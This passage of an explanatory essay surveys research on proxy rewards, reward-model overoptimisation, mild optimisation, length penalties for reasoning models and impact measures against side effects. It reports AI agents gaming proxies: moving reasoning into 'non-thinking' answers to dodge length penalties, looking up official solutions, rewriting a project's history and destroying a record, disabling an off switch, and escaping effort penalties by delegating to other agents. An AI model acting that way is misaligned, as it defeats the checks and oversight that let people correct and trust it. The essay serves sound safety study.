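The score is measured relative to the starting model's. The constant α sets how fast the model improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The experimenters also tested best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The formula for this method was d × (α − βd). The table shows the reinforcement-learning curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5.

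| KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 25 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.51 |

By a divergence of 55, the model has lost all its improvement, and beyond that it is worse than when it started. This decline does not show in the proxy score, which appeared to keep growing roughly in proportion to d. For reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across reward model sizes while β changed smoothly with size, which let the experimenters predict where the gold score would peak.

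*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgement standing in for the truth, the same formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. It also lists some partial remedies, including combining several reward models and scoring uncertain answers pessimistically.

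The 2024 experiments included a correction for length, meant to counter the drift towards long answers. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but it did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A designer who adds a penalty for each known fault, such as an energy penalty to stop floods, should likewise expect the agent to find some other fault in the score.

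The numbers do not transfer to an energy penalty. A reward model's errors come partly from limited size and data, so a larger one can be a better guide to what people want. An energy meter isn't trained, and making it more accurate does not make it any better at detecting damage to vases. Under an energy penalty, the outcome also need not improve before it gets worse. If a robot already carries the box and only has to choose a route, any energy saving comes from walking through the vase, so the outcome gets worse from the start.

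### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

The language-model curves are smooth, but an agent can also change its behaviour suddenly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments. The experimenters trained agents of different capability on each proxy and also scored them on the true reward. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and for four of those five, the decline came with a sharp change in behaviour at some level of capability.

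One environment was a motorway with a slip road, where the agent controlled some of the cars. The true reward was for a short average journey time, and one proxy was for a high average speed. Less capable agents merged sensibly, but a more capable agent learned to stop its car on the slip road and block the traffic behind it. The cars already on the motorway then went faster, which raised the average speed, while everyone on the slip road waited.

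The experimenters sorted their proxies into three types, and an energy penalty can have all three faults at once. Misweighting means the proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions, as when λ is too high or too low. An ontological fault means the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as joules to stand for damage. A fault of scope means the proxy measures too small an area, as when a meter records only the robot's own energy use.

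Four of the nine proxies caused no such decline. The experimenters built the proxies themselves, so we can't use the proportion that failed to estimate how often a real designer's proxy would fail. The sharp changes are the more useful finding, because if an agent behaves well under an energy penalty and its developers then replace the model behind it with a stronger one, the earlier tests may be a poor guide to the new agent's behaviour.

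Greater capability doesn't always make the results worse. In the 2024 experiments on preferences, smaller language models relied more on simple features such as length. The models had to learn what people preferred as well as act on it, and the smaller ones learned a cruder approximation. An agent with a fixed energy formula has no learned approximation to improve, so all of its extra capability can go into finding ways to lower the energy that the formula measures.

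Cheating also affects how people measure the most capable agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. The horizon is longer if METR counts runs that pass by cheating as successes rather than failures. Someone testing an energy-penalised agent would have to make a similar decision about a job done with power from a neighbour's socket, because the agent's meter would miss that power and the job would look very efficient.

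### Stopping before the fall

If the true reward rises before it falls, a designer could stop optimising the proxy in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this pattern in small decision problems where the experimenters could calculate both the proxy reward and the true reward exactly. The true reward eventually fell in roughly a fifth of their experiments.

Their stopping rule comes from geometry. In a small problem, a point can represent each policy, with coordinates that record how often the agent takes each action in each state. A reward is then a direction, and a policy scores well if its point lies far along it. Let θ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. At first, training can move the point straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as θ is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the point reaches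 the edge of what is possible and has to slide along it, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. The step is sure to raise the true reward only while

φ + θ < 90°

If θ is 30 degrees, for example, the designer stops training once φ reaches 60 degrees. The rule prevented any fall in the true reward in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of the problem. This is because it stops early enough for the worst case, even when further training would do no harm.

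To use the rule with an energy penalty, a designer would need an upper limit on θ, the disagreement between the penalised score and the intended goal. Nobody has such a limit for an agent that works in an ordinary house or on a company's computers. For the robot that only has to choose its route past the vase, a designer following the rule would not start optimising the penalised score.

### Staying close to known behaviour

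Designers often know only that a proxy has been a fair guide to how people or existing machines behave. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. It calls a proxy correlated if the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, across the situations and actions produced by a base policy, such as the way people typically drive. Reward hacking then means optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns.

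In the traffic example, average speed qualifies as a proxy for journey time because the two are clearly related under typical human driving. That relationship no longer holds under the trained agent, which earns a lower true reward than typical human drivers. The energy proposal is similar because the link between energy and destruction also comes from ordinary behaviour.

The definition also leads to a guarantee, provided the agent does not move too far from the base policy. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

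true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) ÷ r

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the agent's behaviour differs from the base policy's. It is calculated by squaring the change in how often each combination of situation and action occurs, dividing by how often that combination occurs under the base policy, and adding up the results. The formula follows from splitting the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and an unrelated remainder. The remainder averages zero under the base policy, and χ² limits how far the agent can shift that average.

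Suppose r is 0.6 and the agent takes one action 2% of the time, where the base policy took it 1% of the time, and keeps its other actions in the same proportions to each other. Then χ² is about 0.01, and any proxy gain above 0.08 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. If the agent takes the action half the time, χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain has to exceed 3.9 standard deviations. If the base policy never took the action, χ² is infinite and no proxy gain guarantees a true gain.

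*Correlated Proxies* proposes subtracting a penalty based on √χ² from the proxy reward during training. The usual penalty for language models, based on the KL divergence, compares only the actions chosen by the policy being trained and a reference policy, so it can miss large effects. A robot that turns left once instead of right changes only one choice, but it may spend the next hour in a different room. The χ² penalty compares how much time the two policies spend in each situation, so it takes the whole hour into account. In experiments ranging from traffic control to language models, it prevented reward hacking more effectively than the usual penalty.

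A designer could combine the χ² penalty with an energy penalty. For a household robot whose base policy already walks round vases, the combined score would let it save energy by moving more smoothly while heavily penalising routes it has hardly ever taken. The base policy has to be acceptably safe already, and the robot would be slow to adopt new methods, even harmless ones. The protection would also come mostly from the χ² penalty, because without the energy penalty the robot would use more electricity but still walk round the vase.

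## Does charging an agent for effort make it search less, and is that safer?

The energy penalty has so far covered only the agent's actions, but planning also uses energy. If the penalty includes the energy used by the agent's own computer, every plan the agent examines lowers its score, and at some point the penalty for searching further exceeds the likely gain. The agent may then stop before it reaches the extreme plans on which a proxy fails. Researchers use the term mild optimisation for stopping at a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

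The box-moving robot illustrates how this could help. Suppose its computer draws 50 watts and λ is 0.001 points per joule, so two seconds of thought lower its score by 0.1 points. Suppose also that it can roughly guess how much another plan might add. If it first thinks of walking round the vase, it has no reason to look further, because walking through the vase would add only 0.04 points. It also stops if it first thinks of walking through the vase. If it first thinks of the flood, which scores about 49 points less than either walk, it keeps looking.

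If a robot penalised for thinking is equally likely to think of either walk first, it therefore breaks the vase half the time, while a robot that compares all the plans without a penalty always breaks it. The penalty raises the average outcome, as the designer values it, from 50 points to 75. It works by keeping the robot from dropping the harmless plan for a harmful one that scores slightly better, but it doesn't make the robot think of the harmless plan first.

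### Proposals for a lazy AI

The forum post *Laziness in AI* notes that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, yet people of ordinary intelligence rarely try to take over the world. It attributes this to most people liking comfort and disliking hard work, so it suggests penalising an AI heavily for working hard, especially for working hard right now. In its example, half of the AI's utility depends on staying under a work limit for the next hour, half of the remainder on the hour after that, and so on, so the AI has secured 87.5% of its utility after three hours of moderate work.

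A commenter distinguished two penalties on effort, both measurable in joules. The first penalises the energy an AI uses to reach its goal. This could discourage an AI that values smiling faces from wiring up people's facial muscles, which would take much more energy than speaking kindly to them. The second penalises the computation used in planning, which the commenter hoped would favour simple plans that people could understand and react to. But simple plans can also be destructive, since deleting a folder takes less planning than sorting its contents.

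Megan Kinniment develops the second version in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*. An embedded agent thinks inside the world it acts on, for instance on a chip, so its utility function can depend on how much that chip computes. Kinniment hopes that an agent maximising such a function will choose to search less because that increases its utility.

### When to stop buying tickets

Kinniment illustrates this with a machine that sells tickets at a cost of c each. Every ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and the player can stop at any time and cash in the highest one. If the best ticket so far is worth x, the next one beats it with probability 1 − x, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − x)/2. One more ticket therefore adds (1 − x)²/2 on average, and the player should stop once this is less than c, which happens when

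x > 1 − √(2c)

Looking one ticket ahead is enough because x never falls, so later tickets never have more to add.

| Cost per ticket | Stop once the best exceeds | Average number of tickets | Average value cashed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |

If tickets cost nothing, the player keeps buying until one shows exactly 1. If they cost more than 0.5, the player shouldn't buy any.

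Now suppose the tickets are plans and the numbers are their scores on the task. The agent still maximises its total score, but it behaves like someone who settles for a good enough plan. Kinniment suggests that this mildness might last even if the agent could modify itself. An agent with a built-in rule to settle for less might gain by removing the rule, whereas this agent stops early because doing so gives it the highest total score.

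However, when the agent stops searching depends on what it expects to find. In the earlier example of a nearly perfect proxy, one plan in 1,000 had a score overstated by thousands of points. If the average overstatement is 5,000, an agent that knows this expects each further plan to add about 5 points. A penalty large enough to stop that search would also stop the agent from looking for ordinary plans, which were worth only 2 or 3 points. So a moderate thinking penalty protects against enormous errors only while the agent doesn't know they exist.

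The example also assumes that the agent finds plans at random. A capable agent can direct its search, so it may reach an extreme plan on its second or third attempt. Kinniment acknowledges that real agents face a much more complicated problem than the ticket buyer, and that the effect of a thinking penalty on them may be less simple and less safe.

In practice a designer would probably have to penalise all of the agent's computing, including what it needs to carry out a plan. That makes it hard to adjust how long the agent searches without also changing which plans it prefers. A possible benefit is that the agent may switch itself off once it has finished its task and has nothing to gain from further computing.

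### A flawed penalty that partly protects itself

Kinniment doesn't expect anyone to define a thinking penalty without loopholes. An agent could, for example, escape the penalty by moving its computing to a machine that the penalty doesn't cover, and it would then score extremely well. But Kinniment claims that even a flawed penalty makes the agent less likely to find the loopholes. Until the agent escapes, it is still penalised for thinking, so it tends to take the first acceptable action it finds. If many actions are acceptable and few of them are escapes, it will probably take one that isn't an escape.

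The protection ends with the first escape. From the next step on, thinking is free and the agent searches as hard as it can. If the chance of escape at each step is p, the chance of at least one escape in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the total probability over 100 steps is about 63%. To keep it below 1%, the designer would have to reduce p to about 0.01%.

A partial escape from the penalty is also a problem, because an agent that is penalised less for thinking searches harder, which makes the next escape more likely. Kinniment warns that this feedback could cause sudden changes in behaviour when a designer adjusts the penalty's strength or when the agent discovers a larger available reward.

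The penalty's initial protection depends on how easily the agent can think of a way around it. An obscure fault in the penalty's code may stay hidden for a long time. But delegating the work is one of the first ideas most people have, and a software agent may need only one command to start another agent. Kinniment is moderately positive about the general approach but doesn't expect a straightforward version to make real agents stably mild.

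### Sampling from ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different way to limit optimisation, which she called quantilisation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the designer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the actions people might take with the probability that they would take them. The agent ranks these by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top 10%. Actions in that top fraction keep their relative frequencies, so

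chance of choosing an action ≤ its ordinary chance ÷ q

Suppose that each action does some amount of harm, possibly none, that the utility function leaves out. A q-quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times its ordinary level. The limit is 10 times the ordinary level for a 0.1-quantiliser and 100 times for a 0.01-quantiliser. Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more utility while keeping to the same limit.

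Suppose that when people move the box, one in a million floods the house, 2% walk through the vase, and the rest walk round it. A 0.1-quantiliser floods the house at most once in 100,000 attempts, whereas the robot with no penalty did so every time. It breaks the vase at most 20% of the time, and it reaches that limit if its utility includes an energy penalty, because every walk through the vase then scores higher than every walk round it. That is still far less often than the energy-saving robot, which always breaks the vase, but ten times as often as a robot that copies people.

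A thinking penalty offers no such guarantee, but it doesn't require anyone to describe ordinary behaviour. Quantilisation depends heavily on that description and works poorly for repeated choices. If a 0.1-quantiliser makes ten choices separately, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it ordinarily would be.

Small risks also add up, as another commenter on *Laziness in AI* pointed out. Suppose that building a bomb takes ten steps, and that each action the AI takes has a 0.1% chance of being the next step. After 10,000 actions, the AI is slightly more likely than not to have finished the bomb.

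According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can turn out than its score suggests. If actions can be far better than they look but only somewhat worse, either plain maximising or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

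Carey then tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers learned from recordings of people controlling the robot, giving priority to those with the highest proxy scores. In all three tasks, the quantilisers did better on the true reward than the maximisers. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they copied the top 1% of recordings. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

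### The lazy agent's hard-working servant

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss lazy AI in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main argument, in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, is that a person who hates doing more work than necessary seems safe only until they see a chance to create a servant who will work much harder than they do. Even someone who doesn't hate work, but simply stops when the job is done, may find building the servant just as easy as doing the job. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they add that a lazy AI wouldn't mind "curing" its own laziness if it found a lazy enough way to do so.

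This argument is sound against a penalty that covers only the agent's own effort. One reply is to count the servant's effort too, which brings back the difficulty of deciding who counts as a helper. Another is that building a servant also takes effort. If it takes as much as 100 jobs, an agent with only one job has no reason to build one. But building a servant takes less effort as the agent becomes more capable, and a software agent can already get help with very little effort.

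Taylor answers that building a maximiser may be a good way for an agent to get a good enough result, but it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. If people would almost never handle a task by creating a powerful new agent, a quantiliser will rarely do so either. This reply is stronger than hoping the agent won't think of it, but it weakens if people start handing most of their work to AI agents, since delegation would then be ordinary behaviour.

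Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a more capable agent can achieve more with the same effort. They ask people who say they have no great ambitions whether they would still wipe out malaria if a trustworthy genie made it easy. The same point applies to a penalty on thinking. If a better computer uses less energy to examine a plan, so that the penalty for each plan falls from 0.125 to 0.005, the ticket buyer's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the penalty per joule is unchanged. A designer could raise the penalty per joule to compensate, but would need to know how much more capable the agent had become.

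The rest of their case consists of predictions, which they mostly label as such. They expect that training could produce a language model that talks and acts as if it were lazy, but that this laziness would be a "surface patch". They predict it would not last in an AI that developers had made capable enough to cure cancer, or that had begun to modify itself. Their main reason is that, in research so far, a simple drive to push the world in some direction has looked like a more stable basis for planning than a drive to push only a little and never build anything that pushes harder.

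Kinniment's ticket buyer partly answers this. It maximises a single score, so it has the simple drive, and it is mild because that score includes effort. This works only if the score counts all the relevant effort, and Kinniment doubts anyone can arrange that. Nobody has tested either side's view on an AI that can redesign itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that companies won't make lazy AIs, because customers want hard-working ones. This looks only partly right, because companies have begun to penalise their models for thinking too long, to save money on computing. But they also sell settings that make the same models think harder.

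### Charging language models by the token

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computing and therefore energy. A common penalty, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, gives a correct answer

score = 1 − γ × number of tokens

and a wrong answer 0. The weight γ (gamma) plays the part of λ in an energy penalty, and it can be too high in the same way. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer that takes 4,000 tokens scores 0.6, but one that takes 12,000 scores −0.2, which is less than a wrong answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often makes a model perform worse.

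In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless cut 41–46% of an agent's reasoning while largely preserving its performance. They had a language model mark unnecessary parts, such as repetition and padding, and removed them as the agent worked. The timing mattered, though. In one set of tasks, cutting the marked text after the agent's first turn reduced its success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%.

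*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that accuracy collapsed once answers became too short for the model's ability. Designers therefore adjust the penalty to the problem. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes penalties that vary with the model's accuracy and penalties that apply only where they are unlikely to harm it. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that penalises correct answers only above 25,600 tokens, and penalises wrong answers below 3,702 tokens to make the model think longer when it is getting things wrong.

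Some models have also avoided the penalty while still reasoning at length. Some developers give a higher reward for correct answers in a "non-thinking" mode, which is meant to skip reasoning. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model on difficult mathematics problems. Its non-thinking answers averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as many as the 11,976 in thinking mode, because the model had moved its reasoning into the answer. This is an example in a real system of the kind of escape Kinniment described, and there was no sign that the penalty prevented its own evasion.

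Gan and colleagues reduced the problem by setting a separate length limit for each question. A non-thinking answer could be up to twice the average length of the text that followed the reasoning in the model's thinking-mode responses. Longer answers lost points even if they were correct. Token use fell by about half compared with the original models, accuracy improved, and the problem appeared in fewer than 10% of non-thinking answers.

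An agent can also replace thinking with acting. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared the effort settings that companies offer for their models. On tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, the agent called the model an average of 5.4 times at low effort and 21.5 times with reasoning switched off. Running without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as low effort. A penalty on reasoning alone could therefore increase the agent's total energy use.

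The same experiments give some support to the hope that less effort means fewer harmful shortcuts. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol programming tasks in which the project's history could contain the official solution. The agent looked the solution up in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, it still tried to find answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at very high effort. When asked to remove sensitive data from a project, a different model passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort it rewrote the project's history and destroyed a record it was supposed to keep.

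These are differences between settings, and not all the settings penalise length. Sun and colleagues also ran each agent task only once per setting, so the destroyed record may have been due to chance. The difference in looking up solutions is too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from one model.

### Does less thinking mean less checking?

The agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments also checked their work more at higher effort. On a set of command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest effort settings, the average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3. An agent that saves effort is therefore likely to check less, though it may lose little accuracy as a result. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that models trained with a length penalty that adapted to the problem dropped redundant checks with minimal loss of accuracy, even outside the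 mathematics they had trained on.

But these are mostly checks on whether the task is done. Checking for side effects means looking for anything else that has changed, and nobody appears to have measured how a thinking penalty affects that. In the closest study, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed, so any change to the program was unnecessary. Agents made such changes in 35–65% of cases.

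More thinking hardly helped. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the program alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest effort setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error. Telling it to reproduce the bug first, and that it could leave the program alone if there was nothing to fix, had a much larger effect, raising the share from 60.5% to 88.5%. But this instruction also made the agent more likely to wrongly leave a program alone when an earlier fix was incomplete.

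Training for short reasoning can also weaken safety behaviour unrelated to answer length. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Qwen3-8B trained to keep to a requested length. It responded safely to 58.8% of harmful requests, compared with 68.8% for the original, and its completion rate on harmful multi-step tasks rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. Telling the original model to be concise led to fewer safe responses but also fewer completed harmful tasks. A training method that took safety into account reduced safe responses by less and did not increase harmful task completion, so the damage depends on how developers shorten the reasoning.

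How a thinking penalty affects side effects depends mostly on whether the agent's score includes them. Suppose the agent loses 0.02 points for the thinking needed to look for a vase, and there is a 5% chance that one is in the way. If the agent would lose 50 points for breaking it, looking saves 2.5 points on average, far more than the penalty. But if the score leaves the vase out, looking gains nothing, so even a tiny penalty gives the agent a reason not to look.

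A designer could reward the checks directly. In *PAPO* (2026), a model rewarded for both its final answers and the quality of its working included explicit checks in 47.7% of its correct answers to a set of mathematics problems, compared with 22.7% for a model rewarded only for its final answers. A designer could also exempt checking from the thinking penalty, but the agent would then gain by presenting its planning as checking, much as the models that Gan and colleagues studied presented their reasoning as part of their answers.

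## Do penalties designed to measure side effects do better?

Impact measures are meant to count side effects, such as a broken vase, against the agent without a list of everything it might break. Energy and thinking penalties don't count the damage itself. In small test worlds, the best impact measures prevent damage that an energy penalty would allow or even encourage, and one has reduced damage in a much larger simulation. But they are also proxies, and most need a forecast of how the agent's actions will change its surroundings, while the simplest energy penalty needs only an energy meter.

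### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure. The baseline is the state of the world with which the penalty compares the agent's results, and the deviation measure is a formula for how far apart the two are. At each step,

score = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

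akeshet's penalty on additional energy already has this form. Its baseline is the world under the null action, and its deviation is a number of joules.

The penalty has to discourage side effects without preventing the effects a task requires. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot with a vase in its path to a robot making an omelette. Breaking the vase saves the first robot only a little time, so a moderate penalty outweighs the gain. Making an omelette earns a large reward and requires breaking eggs, so the second robot still makes it under the same penalty. A ban on all irreversible acts would prevent the robots from breaking either the vase or the eggs.

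The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of moves with or without taking the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent took the dish away under the two more refined deviation measures they tested.

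The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had taken the null action from the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent now leaves it alone. But another problem appears with a different conveyor belt, which carries a vase that will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. With many versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty counts an intact vase as a deviation for as long as it stays intact.

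Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it off, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Some damage comes later than the action that causes it. For example, a vase is still whole just after the agent puts it on the belt. The penalty therefore compares two predicted futures, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

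### Measuring the deviation

A designer could measure deviation by how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this measure unreachability. It gives any irreversible act the maximum penalty, so an agent that has to break one egg gets no extra penalty for also setting fire to the kitchen.

Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many possible states of the world the agent has lost access to:

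deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) is the reachability of s from x. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version it also falls with the number of steps needed.

Suppose a robot can stand on the left or right of a room with two vases, each whole or broken. While both vases are whole, the robot can reach all eight possible states. After it breaks one vase it can reach only four, so the deviation is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach two, and the deviation is 0.75. Each breakage raises the penalty, but by less than the one before. In a room with ten vases, the first breakage adds 0.5 to the deviation and the tenth adds less than 0.001. The penalty is also the same for a museum piece as for a supermarket vase, unless the designer gives some states more weight. Krakovna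 and colleagues suggest learning such weights from people's feedback.

Attainable utility preservation uses goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with its task, and subtracts

penalty = λ × average over the goals of |value after the action − value after the null action|

The value of a goal is the most the agent could earn if it pursued that goal. Suppose there are three goals (filling the vase, reaching the window and sorting the books) and the robot could earn 10 points on each. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to 0 and doesn't change the others, so the average change is about 3.3. If the robot instead picks up a master key that would let it earn 15 points on every goal, the average change is 5. The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. Picking up a key takes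 almost no energy, so this measure penalises a kind of power-seeking that an energy penalty misses.

Penalising an agent for increasing what it can reach or achieve, as well as for reducing it, can also affect whether the agent lets people switch it off. Krakovna and colleagues tested several penalties in a small world with an off switch, using the inaction baseline. Agents penalised only for reductions disabled the switch, and agents penalised for changes in either direction left it alone. However, penalising increases can discourage improvements that people would welcome.

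Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want something else done in the same place later. Their agent earns a bonus for keeping possible future tasks feasible:

bonus = weight × average over possible tasks of γ^max(n, n′)

Here n is the number of steps the task would take from the state the agent has produced, n′ is the number from the inaction baseline, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. The agent gets the full bonus when its current task ends and a small fraction of it at each earlier step. If γ is 0.99, a task 10 steps away contributes about 0.90 and one 30 steps away about 0.74. Breaking a vase makes n infinite for any task that needs it, so that task contributes nothing.

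The maximum in the formula stops the agent from earning extra by making a task easier than it would otherwise be. In the sushi restaurant, if the agent does nothing, the customer eats the sushi and any future task that needs it becomes impossible. The agent therefore gets no credit for such a task whatever it does, so it has no reason to grab the dish. In a world without chance events, this bonus gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

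### Results in small worlds

The 2018 experiments tested each baseline with each deviation measure. Besides the two conveyor belt environments, they included one in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never move it again, while on a slightly longer path it pushes the box to one side, where it can still move it. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

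| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Box in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi away | rescues the vase | pushes the box aside |
| Inaction | leaves the sushi alone | rescues the vase, then puts it back | pushes the box aside |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi alone | rescues the vase | pushes the box aside |

Attainable utility did about as well. Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline. Even if the agent pushes the box aside, it ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Both paths therefore got the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one.

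These worlds also suggest how an energy penalty would perform. If every move takes the same energy, the penalty counts moves. The box world already has such a penalty, 1 point per move, and an agent with no other penalty jammed the box in the corner. A move counts the same whether the next square holds a vase or nothing, so no weight on the penalty can make the agent prefer a longer, harmless path. In the sushi restaurant the two routes are equally long, so the penalty favours neither. It would work well on the vase belt, where putting the vase back takes extra moves. The agent would leave the vase in safety, but only because it avoids every move that earns nothing.

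The impact measures had help in these tests that the designer of a household robot does not have. For each penalty, the experimenters tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what the null action would do.

The 2020 experiments set the weight more realistically, at the highest value that still let the agent complete its task. They used the sushi restaurant, the box, a vase on the shortest path to the goal, and a puzzle in which the agent collects two coins and may jam two boxes against the walls on the way. The table shows the average number of harmful acts per attempt.

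| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase on the path | Box | Coins and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect result in the last row comes from an exact calculation, which ran out of memory on a larger puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An agent that used a small neural network to estimate the bonus could handle that puzzle, and committed about one harmful act per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. Elsewhere it was less reliable than the exact method, averaging 0.12 broken vases and 0.22 jammed boxes per attempt. Exact relative reachability also becomes impractical in large worlds because it compares every state with every other, which means a million pairs for a thousand states.

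### A larger test world

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing unwanted red ones. Nearby green patterns are easy to disrupt, but the reward doesn't include them. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are after the agent finishes with where they would have been if it had never acted. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

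Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty, under which the agent loses λ points for each cell that differs from the starting state. The table gives average results. A damage score of 0% means the agent left the green patterns as they would have been without its interference.

| Task | λ | Task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, no spawners | 0 | 48% | 35% |
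| | 1 | 42% | 21% |
| | 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Removing, no spawners | 0 | 76% | 27% |
| | 1 | 70% | 19% |
| | 2 | 53% | 10% |
| Removing, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 28% |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 23% |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1% |

In static environments, the penalty reduces side effects with a tolerable loss of task performance, but it works much less well in environments with spawners. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, the agent spent nearly all of each attempt destroying new yellow cells to return the grid to its starting state, and the disturbance to yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of λ = 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

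In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife levels have billions of possible states, so instead of trying to cover them, they first had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make that number large. This goal has no obvious meaning, and nobody told the agent that green patterns mattered. The table compares the agent with one trained in the same way but without a penalty.

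| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels | slightly higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Building, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Removing | about the same | about 75% |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

The result with spawners is the most impressive, because a penalty on every change from the starting state usually left the agent with no reward in that setting. In static environments, that cruder penalty sometimes prevented more damage than the attainable utility penalty did, but its agents earned less reward.

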